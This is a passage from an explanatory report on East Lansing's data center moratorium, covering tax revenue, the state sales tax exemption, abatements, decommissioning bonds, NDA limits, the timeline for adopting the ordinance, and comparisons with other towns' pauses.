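| All city property tax | $720,000 | $379,000 | $1.64 million | $572,000 |

The smaller center's $552,000 would have covered about a third of April's deficit. That is about 1 percent of the general fund and less than 6 percent of income tax revenue, so one center of that size couldn't replace the income tax. The larger center would pay more, but its operating tax would fall faster, by 65 percent instead of 47 percent, because more of its value is in computers.

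Operators replace their equipment, and each new server starts again at 60 percent. A center that replaced a few racks every year would pay a fairly steady amount, while one that replaced everything at once would pay a large amount and then less each year for several years. The first year's bill would therefore be a poor basis for deciding to hire police officers.

A data center's workforce adds very little income tax revenue. The University of Michigan found that most of the direct jobs are temporary construction work. East Lansing taxes residents' income at 1 percent and nonresidents' at 0.5 percent. If a center had 15 permanent employees, as Deep Green expected, and each earned $80,000, together they would pay the city between $6,000 and $12,000 a year.

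Local schools would also gain less than the headline value suggests. Commercial equipment is exempt from up to 12 mills of school operating tax, according to Meridian Township's *2026 Summer Tax Rates* (2026), whose table includes the East Lansing school district. That exemption could be worth $288,000 on the smaller center's equipment in the first year.

### What an abatement would cost

An abatement is a temporary cut in property tax, and Michigan cities can offer one to attract a project. Saline Township had to grant one under the court order that settled its lawsuit. The order, issued when the developer valued the data center at $4.8 billion, called for a 50 percent cut for 12 years. Gardner (2026) reported in *Massive data center wins local tax break* that by July 2026 the value had risen to $43 billion and the developer wanted the abatement to cover all of it. That would have been worth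 $147 million a year. The township board approved the cut only for the original $4.8 billion, which reduced it to less than $20 million.

Michigan Public reported that the board also approved a "clawback", which lets the governments involved demand repayment if the developer doesn't meet conditions such as finishing promised site improvements.

The same 50 percent cut, applied to the entire smaller hypothetical center, would leave East Lansing with $276,000 in operating tax in the first year and $145,000 when the equipment was seven years old. The city might reasonably ask whether that money was worth the trouble. If it offered an abatement, it should put a dollar limit in the agreement, since Saline Township saved a great deal by holding the developer to an earlier figure.

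### The state's tax exemption

The biggest tax break for data centers comes from the state, which waives its 6 percent sales and use tax on their equipment. (Use tax is the equivalent of sales tax for things bought elsewhere and used in Michigan.) The older of the exemption's two versions, from 2015, is for "qualified" data centers, which must earn at least 75 percent of their revenue from unaffiliated companies that rent space in them. It has no energy or water conditions, and its job requirement applies to the industry statewide.

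The legislature added "enterprise" data centers in 2024, with hyperscale projects mainly in mind. Supporters pointed to incentives in other states, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Use & Sales Tax; Enterprise Data Center*, and the University of Michigan counts 36 states that have them. An enterprise center has to:

- invest at least $250 million in equipment
- create 30 jobs that pay 150 percent of a median wage set by the state
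- get 90 percent of its electricity from clean sources
- use municipal water
- meet a recognized green building standard within three years
- pay an electric rate that keeps households from subsidizing it

The Michigan Strategic Fund, a state development agency, must certify the project before the company buys the equipment, and it can't certify new projects after 2029. The exemption lasts until 2050, or until 2065 on a brownfield (previously developed and often contaminated land). If the state revokes a certificate, the company must repay all the tax it saved, or half if ten years have passed.

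A data center that buys the minimum $250 million of equipment would save $15 million through the tax exemption, or $500,000 for each required job. Bridge Michigan says a facility could save hundreds of millions of dollars, which would require more than $3 billion in purchases.

The state gives up this revenue, including money for its School Aid Fund. The exemption doesn't cover East Lansing's property tax. It also gives the city some protection, because an enterprise data center can't accept a local property tax break unless every affected local government approves it.

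Small centers in East Lansing might not qualify. Deep Green's whole $120 million project cost less than half the required equipment investment, though it isn't clear whether that figure included its customers' computers. A larger center might struggle to meet the energy condition if it had to buy its power from BWL, whose supply was only 21 percent renewable, according to its general manager. "Clean" energy can include more than renewables, but a center would probably still need a special arrangement with BWL to reach 90 percent. State guidelines don't make clear when a center has to reach that level, and several groups have asked the state to require it from the first day. City staff should check that requiring BWL power doesn't make this condition harder to meet.

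### Attempts to repeal or tighten it

Lawmakers from both parties have attacked the exemption. On December 17, 2025, Rep. Dylan Wegela and 11 co-sponsors introduced bills to repeal it, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 5396* (2025). Michigan Chronicle's *Tax Breaks for Michigan Data Centers Under Fire from Bipartisan Coalition* reported that companies had claimed $13 million by then, but that Wegela expected the total to "grow exponentially" with nearly two dozen projects planned. At 6 percent, $13 million is the tax on about $217 million of purchases, less than the minimum for a single enterprise center, so little of the expected cost has appeared yet.

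In April 2026 Rep. Reggie Miller proposed keeping the exemption but tightening its conditions on clean energy, environmental damage, jobs and reporting, according to MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 5790* (2026). A companion bill would add a labor requirement for construction, according to LegiScan's *House Bill No. 5785* (2026).

*Michigan Data Center Tax Breaks Could Be Repealed Under New State Legislation* (Ford, 2026) reports that Sen. Jim Runestad took up repeal again in September. His plan would undo the 2024 changes, presumably leaving the older exemption for centers that rent out space, with its original end date of 2035. Wegela's bills would eliminate the data center exemption altogether. The exemption was still in force when Runestad announced his plan. East Lansing's rules should work with or without the exemption, and a developer's revenue forecast that depends on it deserves some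 caution.

### Can the city hold a developer to its forecast?

Planning staff suggested in May that the city look into property tax guarantees. The University of Michigan describes one from Dickinson County, where the developers of the Groveland Mine Solar project promised local governments a minimum payment. The developers still pay the minimum if the state changes its depreciation tables and the tax bill falls, and they pay the higher amount if the bill rises.

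In East Lansing, a guarantee that tracked expected depreciation would protect the city against new depreciation tables, but its revenue would still fall as the computers aged. A flat guarantee of $552,000 would be much more useful, because the smaller center's operator would owe $261,000 on top of the ordinary tax when the equipment was seven years old.

The city probably can't require such a promise as a condition of zoning approval. The University of Michigan warns that cities have limited power to require community benefits through zoning, or to enforce them if a developer backs out. The same problem affects the packages Singh mentioned. A promise is easier to enforce when the developer gets a public subsidy in return, such as a tax abatement. East Lansing could therefore end up giving up some tax revenue to guarantee the rest, which makes sense only if the city would be happy with the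 amount guaranteed after the abatement.

A developer could volunteer a guarantee as part of a conditional rezoning, and a company that needed rezoning for a large center would have a strong reason to do so. The city would have less bargaining power over a small center that already fit an industrial parcel.

### What if the data center closes?

Neither taxes nor guarantees are worth much if the operator goes bankrupt. Jackson (2026) reported in *Michigan lawmakers continue call for data center moratorium* that opponents at a June rally in Lansing worried residents could be left to clean up obsolete data centers. According to Bridge Michigan, some critics think AI companies are overvalued and that towns could get stuck with centers nobody needs. The head of the tech industry group NetChoice told the outlet that demand requires a new hyperscale center every week. East Lansing doesn't have to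 decide who is right, because a bond costs an operator relatively little if the center never closes.

The workgroup wants each applicant to submit a decommissioning plan for removing equipment and cleaning up the site after closure. East Lansing Info reported that bonds would back the developer's construction, landscaping and decommissioning obligations.

A surety bond is a promise by a third party, usually an insurance company, that the operator will do the work. The operator pays the insurer a yearly fee, often a small percentage of the bond's value. The city receives no money unless the operator fails to do the work, in which case the city declares a default and makes a claim. The insurer then either arranges the work or pays the city what it costs, up to the bond's limit, and tries to recover the money from the operator. The city is protected even if the operator is bankrupt, because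 the insurer bears that loss.

The three bonds would cover different periods. A construction bond would pay to finish or secure the site if the developer stopped halfway, and the city would release it after inspecting the completed work. A landscaping bond would typically last another year or two and would pay to replace any of the trees screening the building that died in that time. The decommissioning bond would have to last as long as the data center.

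An engineer normally sets the bond amount by estimating what the city would have to pay a contractor, then adding a margin for surprises. Suppose removal would cost $2 million and the margin is 15 percent, making the bond $2.3 million. If costs rose 3 percent a year, the city would need a $3.1 million bond after ten years, and the original would cover only about three-quarters of that. The ordinance should therefore require a new estimate every few years. It should also specify whether the engineer may subtract the equipment's resale value, since old servers may be worth little by then and a lender might have first claim on anything valuable.

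Michigan's Zoning Enabling Act lets cities require a bond, cash deposit or letter of credit to make sure developers complete the improvements in an approved plan. This suits construction and landscaping better than removing a facility decades later, so the city might do better to make the decommissioning bond a condition of the special use permit and have its attorney check the wording.

It is harder to decide what the operator should remove. The University of Michigan suggests borrowing language from solar and battery projects, where the aim is usually to clear the land. But on a 2.5-acre lot in East Lansing, the next owner might want to use the building as a warehouse or laboratory. The plan could require the operator to remove generators, fuel tanks, batteries, coolant and rooftop equipment, and to demolish the building only if nobody reused it within a set time. The plan also needs a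 clear trigger, such as 12 months without operation, or an owner could avoid the obligation by leaving one room of computers running.

A decommissioning bond would pay to clean up the site after a data center closed, but it wouldn't replace the lost tax revenue. Whoever bought the site would pay less tax than the data center had.

### Why developers ask for secrecy

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract to keep information confidential. Developers often have practical reasons to want a city to sign one. Landowners may raise their prices if they learn that a rich technology company is buying, and competitors could learn where the company plans to expand. The company might also want to protect details of its security or equipment while it compares several towns.

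These reasons are strongest before the developer has secured a site, which is also when residents' objections could change the most. Bridge Michigan found that proposals often become public only once developers ask local officials for a zoning change or another approval.

East Lansing Info cites Saline as a place that used NDAs to advance a data center quickly and secretly. It doesn't report who signed them or what they covered. Limits on NDAs wouldn't have prevented the lawsuit that let the Saline Township project go ahead.

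A better-documented dispute over secrecy took place in The Dalles, Oregon. In 2021 the city sued a newspaper, *The Oregonian*, to avoid releasing figures on Google's water use, which it treated as a trade secret. The city gave up the next year and released them. Residents had an obvious interest in the figures because the town's water supply was limited, and publishing an annual total seems unlikely to have helped a competitor much.

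State law can also impose secrecy. Sen. Jim Runestad's *Runestad seeks to repeal data center sales and use tax exemptions* says the 2024 legislation prevents Michigan's economic development agency from releasing information about data centers that apply for or use the exemption. If so, East Lansing would have to ask the developer whether it had applied.

### What the city could limit

The workgroup hopes to restrict NDAs between applicants and the city's elected or appointed officials, staff and contractors, if the city attorney confirms that the city can do so. The council can surely limit which NDAs its own staff sign, and it can put a similar term in its contracts with consultants. Rules for elected officials may be harder to enforce. These restrictions also fit poorly in a zoning ordinance, which regulates land, and a separate policy on officials' conduct might be easier to defend.

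A package of state Senate bills from June would limit public officials' ability to sign NDAs for data center projects, according to *New data center regulations proposed in the Michigan Senate* (Jackson, 2026). The legislation could settle the matter before East Lansing does. Governor Gretchen Whitmer supports the package, according to *Michigan Senate Democrats push for stricter data center energy, worker rules* (Hermani, 2026).

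Michigan's Freedom of Information Act limits what a city can keep secret under an NDA. Anyone can request a city's records, and officials can't waive that right by signing an NDA. The act lets a city withhold trade secrets and commercial information that a company volunteers for use in developing policy, but only if the city manager or an elected official authorized a promise of confidentiality. A promise from a planner acting alone wouldn't be enough. The city must also keep a public description of what it received.

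That exemption also doesn't cover information that a company must submit to get a license or other benefit from the government, and a special use permit or rezoning would very likely count as such a benefit. East Lansing could therefore make more information public by asking for it in the application, including the center's power and water use and the name of the company that will use the computers. Otherwise the application may give only a name that reveals little, such as RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC, the company that sued Saline Township.

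The act covers records, though, and residents have to know enough to request them. It doesn't require officials to talk about phone calls. East Lansing staff agreed in March to tell the council about informal inquiries, but a planner who had signed an NDA might not be able to keep that promise.

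## How does the pause become permanent law, and how have other towns fared?

East Lansing's draft rules need two public hearings and a council vote before they become law. The pause ends on March 17, 2027. On an ordinary meeting schedule, the council would have to introduce the ordinance by mid-December 2026 for it to take effect by then.

No local news outlet had reported an introduction, hearing or vote by December 5. The rules are probably still a staff draft. East Lansing Info reported in late October that the council probably wouldn't see a final draft until December or later. In October the workgroup was waiting for the city attorney's view on non-disclosure agreements, and a few weeks earlier the staff were still looking for technical experts. The council may, however, have introduced an ordinance on November 17, the earliest date the staff gave, without attracting coverage.

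### From draft to ordinance

Under East Lansing's 2022 zoning text, the council first introduces an ordinance and refers it to the Planning Commission. Introducing it doesn't commit the council to anything.

The commission must then hold a hearing. Michigan law requires the city to publish a newspaper notice at least 15 days beforehand and to include where people can read the proposed text. The city must also mail the notice to any utility, telecommunications company or railroad that has registered with the clerk. For a rezoning or special use permit, the city would also write to everyone within 300 feet of the site. A text amendment has no single site, so people who live beside the industrial parcels probably won't get a letter.

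After the hearing, the commission sends the council its recommendation and a summary of the comments. State law would let the council vote without holding its own hearing, but East Lansing's zoning text requires one. The council sets the hearing date once it has the commission's report, and the city publishes a second notice at least 15 days before the hearing.

The council can vote on the night of its hearing, with or without changes to the text. If residents objected to the hyperscale class, for example, the council could delete it that evening. A large rewrite would be riskier, because opponents could complain that the final version never had a hearing. The council could send the changes back to the commission, but that would take more time.

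Adoption takes three votes, even if some of the five members are absent. Landowners might be able to raise that to four with a protest petition, which state law allows against any amendment to a city's zoning ordinance. Those who can petition include the owners of 20 percent of the land "included in the proposed change". The owners of the industrial parcels could argue that this means their land, since the new rules would apply there. Michigan State University's two parcels wouldn't count because they are publicly owned. If the other six are the same size, the owners of any two would have a third of the land, enough for a valid petition.

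An owner who hoped to sell to a developer would have a reason to sign one. The city could reply that no land is "included" in a text amendment, because every parcel stays in its present district. Having four votes would still be safer.

Once the council adopts the ordinance, the city files it with the clerk and has 15 days to publish a notice of adoption. The rules take effect seven days after publication, unless the council picks a later date.

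The ordinance would have no end date, but the council could still amend it. The Planning Commission must report to the council at least once a year on how the zoning ordinance is working and recommend changes. If the noise limits turned out to be wrong, the council would have to go through both hearings again to change them.

### Counting back from March 17

The legal waiting periods total 37 days, with 15 before each of the two hearings and seven after publication. Even with a few more days for newspapers to print the notices, the council could introduce the ordinance as late as the first days of February, but both bodies would then need to call special meetings and make every decision on the first night.

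Ordinary meetings are further apart. In 2026 the council met on the third Tuesday of January and March, and the Planning Commission met on the second Wednesday of May. The dates below are estimates based on each body meeting monthly on its day and the city publishing the adopted ordinance a week after the vote.

| Step | Introduced November 17 | Introduced December 15 | Introduced January 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
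| Last day to publish notice of the commission's hearing | November 24 | December 29 | January 26 |
| Planning Commission hearing and recommendation | December 9 | January 13 | February 10 |
| Council sets its own hearing | December 15 | January 19 | February 16 |
| Council hearing and vote | January 19 | February 16 | March 16 |
| Rules in force | February 2 | March 2 | March 30 |

An ordinance introduced on December 15, the latest workable date on this calendar, would meet the deadline with 15 days to spare. One introduced on January 19 would miss it by 13 days.

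If the ordinance is introduced in January, the council could still pass it in time by holding one special meeting. On February 16 it would schedule the hearing, and it would publish the notice the next day. It would then hold the hearing and vote on March 4, and publish the ordinance by March 9. This schedule would work on paper, but a missed newspaper deadline or a second evening of debate would make the council too late. If the council has other regular meetings, it would have a little more time.

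A property owner could also cause a delay. Anyone with an interest in a proposed provision can request a hearing by certified mail, and the council has to grant it and give the owner 15 days' notice. An owner who wrote early could speak at the hearing already scheduled, but if the letter arrived in the last two weeks before the vote, the council might need to hold another hearing.

In October, Bartley forecast a date in late December or early 2027. If that date was for the introduction, the later part of that range is already too late for the council's usual schedule.

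### Could voters block the ordinance?

Section 402 of the state's Zoning Enabling Act lets voters in counties and townships petition for a public vote on a new zoning ordinance, but it doesn't cover cities. East Lansing's zoning text still seems to give city voters this way to block an ordinance. Under the text, an ordinance won't take effect on the normal schedule if someone files notice of a petition "in accordance with" section 402.

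The clause may be a drafting mistake with no effect, but a resident could argue that the city meant to adopt the section 402 procedure for itself. Mason is also a city, and its residents suspended their council's data center ordinance by petition, so their right to do so presumably came from somewhere else, such as the city charter. It is unclear whether East Lansing's charter allows such petitions for zoning.

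The answer could determine whether the city has a gap in March. Under section 402, one registered voter can delay an ordinance until 30 days after publication by filing a notice within the first seven. Opponents use that time to collect signatures equal to 15 percent of the local vote in the last election for governor. If they collect enough, the delay lasts until an election.

If the council voted on February 16 and published the ordinance on February 23, the 30-day wait would end on March 25, eight days after the moratorium ends. If section 402 applied, one resident could create a gap by filing a notice, even if nobody then signed the petition. An ordinance introduced on November 17 would have completed the same wait in late February, so by missing that date the city may have lost its main protection against a gap. The city attorney should determine whether section 402 applies before the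 council sets a timetable.

### If the pause runs out first

If a developer applied on March 18 and no new rules were in place, the existing zoning ordinance would apply, without the workgroup's limits on noise, cooling or size. Once the planners had decided how to classify a data center, the council couldn't reject a compliant plan just because better rules were on the way.

A gap of a few weeks would probably do little harm. State law protects a land use that is lawful when new zoning takes effect, but a company that has only filed an application isn't yet using the land as a data center. If the council adopted the ordinance soon afterward, the project would most likely have to comply, and a sensible developer would consider that before paying for detailed plans. A long gap would be riskier because a developer might get a permit and start building.

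State law lets places writing their first zoning ordinance adopt an interim one, which can last a year and be renewed for up to two more years. East Lansing has had a zoning ordinance for decades, so this option doesn't apply.

The council could also extend the moratorium again, although courts are likely to be more skeptical of a pause that lasts more than a year. A 60-day extension to finish an ordinance that has already had a hearing would be much easier to defend than another six months of study.

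Big Rapids Charter Township has planned for this problem. Its one-year moratorium allows extensions of six months or less, with a waiver process after extensions beyond 12 months, according to *Michigan Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory of the state's pauses. East Lansing could copy the waiver process, which its pause seems to lack.

### Towns that have written rules

Few Michigan towns are known to have gone from a pause to a lasting ordinance. As of April 29, *Michigan Moratoria* had 34 entries. Only Mason's had produced an adopted ordinance, and the council had already repealed it. Most of the other pauses were only a few months old, too new to judge. The original terms of a dozen were due to end by mid-August, but there is little information on how many led to rules.

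The council of the City of Howell, which is separate from Howell Township, has introduced a finished ordinance for "high resource demand facilities", a category that includes data centers, according to WHMI's *High Resource Demand Facilities Ordinance Drafted In City Of Howell*. Using a broader category partly addresses the complaint, heard in Lansing, that such rules single out one industry. It is unclear whether Wixom has adopted its proposed noise limits, which resemble East Lansing's.

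The Minneapolis City Council narrowly voted on November 12 to require council approval for every new data center. This was the second choice of people who had campaigned for a ban, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026). East Lansing's special use permit would also put each project before its city council, but the council would not have a veto.

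Columbus, Ohio, began writing rules without first adopting a moratorium, which may have saved time. In July its council was considering three laws on matters such as water use and sewer connections, but no permanent ban. Shillcock (2026) reported in *Columbus City Council pursues data center rules despite ban demands* that residents still wanted a ban. Before a hearing on the proposals, a volunteer collected signatures outside City Hall for a measure to prohibit large data centers.

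### Towns still drafting near the deadline

Pontiac, north of Detroit, is in nearly the same position as East Lansing but about two months ahead. Its council unanimously passed a six-month moratorium on January 21, 2026, after the mayor reported inquiries from developers. In September, Sherman (2026) reported in *Pontiac's data center moratorium expires in January* that city leaders were hurrying to write rules before the deadline. The original six months would have ended in July, so Pontiac must have extended its pause too.

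Pontiac's experience suggests that East Lansing's pace is normal. Pontiac also has to decide before East Lansing does whether to adopt rules, extend its pause again or let it lapse, so East Lansing can learn from what happens there.

Microsoft proposed a data center in a business park in Lowell Township, near Grand Rapids, and residents raised concerns about light, water, noise and electricity rates. The township board held a first reading of a six-month moratorium in the spring and scheduled the second for May 18.

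On November 16 an advisory committee gave the Lowell Township board a proposed ordinance of nearly 30 pages (Meyer, 2026, *Lowell Township leaders review proposed ordinance for potential data center developments*). If the board had adopted the six-month moratorium on May 18, effective immediately, it would have expired about two days after that presentation, and the township would have needed an extension just to review the text. East Lansing had no developer waiting, and its workgroup took seven months from the start of the pause to preview its proposals.

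Hayes Township, in northern Michigan, adopted a 180-day moratorium because of concern about a possible project at the former Big Rock Point nuclear site, although nobody had filed an application. Its board removed an exemption from the draft after a debate about loopholes. The moratorium was due to end around August 9, and it is unclear whether the board extended it.

Cleveland gave itself the least time. In July its council approved a three-month pause, to October 16, with an optional extension of up to three months, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026). The full extension, which the city may not have used, would end the pause in mid-January. Cleveland's government is much larger than East Lansing's, so its staff may work faster, but three months looks optimistic given what happened in Pontiac and Lowell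 Township.

Cleveland's pause is also narrower than East Lansing's because it covers only standalone data centers. A hospital could presumably still add a server room.

### Extensions and end dates

Reno, Nevada, paused new data centers in May and later voted 6 to 1, after a long day of public comment, to extend the pause to August 31, 2027. Young's *Reno extends moratorium on new data centers through August 2027* reports that the council can't lift the extension until new rules are in the city code. The pause doesn't stop projects already running or under construction.

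Unlike East Lansing's council, Reno's gave up the power to end its pause early. Developers therefore can't persuade the council to reopen applications before the rules are ready, but a useful small project has to wait for the whole ordinance, however long the staff take to write it. The pause also doesn't cover the Tahoe Reno Industrial Center, about 15 miles east of downtown, where several companies are building.

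Michigan City, Indiana, was considering a pause that would last until the city added data center rules to its zoning ordinance or until July 31, 2028. In October 2026, that latest end date was almost 22 months away. Gallenberger (2026) reported in *Debate continues over Michigan City data center moratorium language* that residents were worried about diesel generators and fuel storage at a Google data center. Manchester Township, Michigan, has a similar pause, which lasts two years or until the township adopts regulations.

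Kalamazoo's August resolution also allowed the pause to end early if new rules took effect, but limited it to one year. The city commission could extend the pause by resolution if it needed more time, Watershed Voice reported.

East Lansing could use this approach if it needs a second extension. The pause would end when the ordinance took effect, or on a fixed date in May if the council still hadn't adopted one. That would prevent a gap if the process ran a few weeks late, and the fixed date would keep some pressure on the council. A deadline as distant as Michigan City's would remove most of that pressure, and a Michigan court might not accept it.

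### How many places have paused?

At least 52 Michigan communities had adopted data center moratoria by June 2026, according to Michigan Public, which didn't explain how it counted them. Lansing and Kalamazoo have since adopted their own, bringing the total to at least 54, or about 3 percent of Michigan's roughly 1,770 cities, villages and townships. Some of these moratoria have probably expired, so fewer may be in force today.

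*Michigan Moratoria* gives much more detail, including dates, lengths and legal forms, but is less complete. It lists 29 of its 34 entries as in force, four as pending and one as ended. The entries include an Indian tribe, the Ypsilanti water utility and a catch-all for other reported moratoria. They also include Detroit, where the council only asked the mayor to consider withholding permits.

The inventory leaves out East Lansing, whose pause was already six weeks old, and gives no date or length for South Lyon, whose council had adopted a 12-month pause in February. It also mentions a separate count of 51 by the news organization MLive, close to Michigan Public's figure, so the true total in the spring was probably about 50.

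East Lansing's six-month pause was typical. Of the adopted pauses whose length the inventory records, eleven were for about six months and nine were for a year. At least seven places acted with no local project or application before them.

Cities in at least six states (Michigan, Ohio, Nevada, Illinois, Georgia and North Carolina) have adopted pauses, but a reliable national count is harder to find.

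### Planning tool or ban by installments?

Lawyers who advise local governments see a moratorium as a normal part of planning. Michael Homier, who works with Michigan municipalities, told Michigan Public that if a zoning ordinance doesn't address a new land use, officials "owe it to" their residents to write rules that limit the harm. Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association said local governments had often used moratoria this way, for instance when wind turbines arrived in the early 2000s.

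The best argument for this view is how much work it takes to write the rules. Christopher Patterson, another municipal lawyer, said that communities start with their master plans, then decide which districts suit which kinds of data center and set standards for each. Many also commission studies of water, electricity and noise. Patterson called six months to a year a "pretty tight timeline" for all this. If he is right, a city doing the job properly would be expected to need an extension.

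Many towns' first moratorium deadlines were unrealistic. South Lyon's council had considered a six-month pause but adopted 12 months to match a similar one in nearby Northville. East Lansing could have done the same in March and avoided explaining an extension in August. But the shorter first term made the city account for its progress, and MSU Extension's guidance favors starting with six months or less.

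The opposing argument is that a pause can stop a project for good even though each vote only delays it. While it waits, a developer has to keep paying for options on land, and its customers can go elsewhere. Howell Township adopted a six-month moratorium on November 20, 2025, while a developer was seeking to rezone more than 1,000 acres for a roughly $1 billion data center campus linked to Meta. The developer withdrew in December, though the fight over the rezoning may have mattered more than the moratorium. The township later extended its pause.

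The rules that follow a pause can also exclude most data centers. After a year-long moratorium, Clark Township, in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, was reportedly considering an ordinance that would ban commercial and hyperscale data centers and allow only small ones that serve another use. South Lyon's mayor, Stephen Kennedy, said his city's measure didn't keep data centers out but let the city dictate their size, and that in most cases a data center wouldn't be feasible there (Rajkovic, 2026, *City of South Lyon Adopts 12-Month Moratorium on Data Center Applications*).

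Neither argument covers every town. A pause is easier to defend as planning if the town adopts it before anyone has applied, produces a draft on time and ends up with rules that a real company could meet. East Lansing adopted its pause before anyone had applied and has made good progress on a draft, though it is now running late.

The third is uncertain. The night noise limits would be hard to meet on a 2.5-acre parcel, and a larger site would need a rezoning that the council could refuse. If no data center could comply, the critics would be right about the effect of East Lansing's policy, even though the planners used the time in good faith. The city could test this before the vote by asking an engineer to design a small data center for one of the eight parcels and estimate the cost of complying.

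### What the state might do

Michigan senators have introduced bills that would pause data centers across the state for a year. Other Senate bills would instead impose stricter requirements on projects, Michigan Public reported. These are probably the June package that Governor Whitmer supports, which would also limit non-disclosure agreements.

It is unclear whether either set of bills has had a vote. The legislature's two-year session ends this month, and any bill that hasn't passed by then expires. Sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January.

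A statewide pause would help East Lansing if the city's own pause expired before the ordinance was ready, as long as the state law covered new local applications and took effect by March. It would also end the worry that developers turned away by one city will apply in the next. But it would treat a town that had already written careful rules the same as one that had done nothing. If the state pause began soon after East Lansing adopted its ordinance, a developer who met every local standard would still have to wait.

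If statewide standards set a minimum, East Lansing could keep its tighter noise limits and perhaps drop requirements that the state already enforced, especially on electricity, where the city's authority is weak. If they replaced local rules, much of the workgroup's draft could become useless.

Michigan has overridden local zoning before. The Zoning Enabling Act makes local ordinances subject to state laws on power lines, small wireless equipment and large renewable energy projects. The renewable energy law lets state regulators approve some wind and solar projects that local governments oppose. The legislature could add data centers to the act's list with a short amendment.

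The Senate package seems intended to make the rules stricter, so it is more likely to set a minimum standard than to override local rules. East Lansing has little reason to delay its ordinance until the state acts. If a state law later set a higher standard, the council could amend the ordinance, which until then would determine how the city handles an application.
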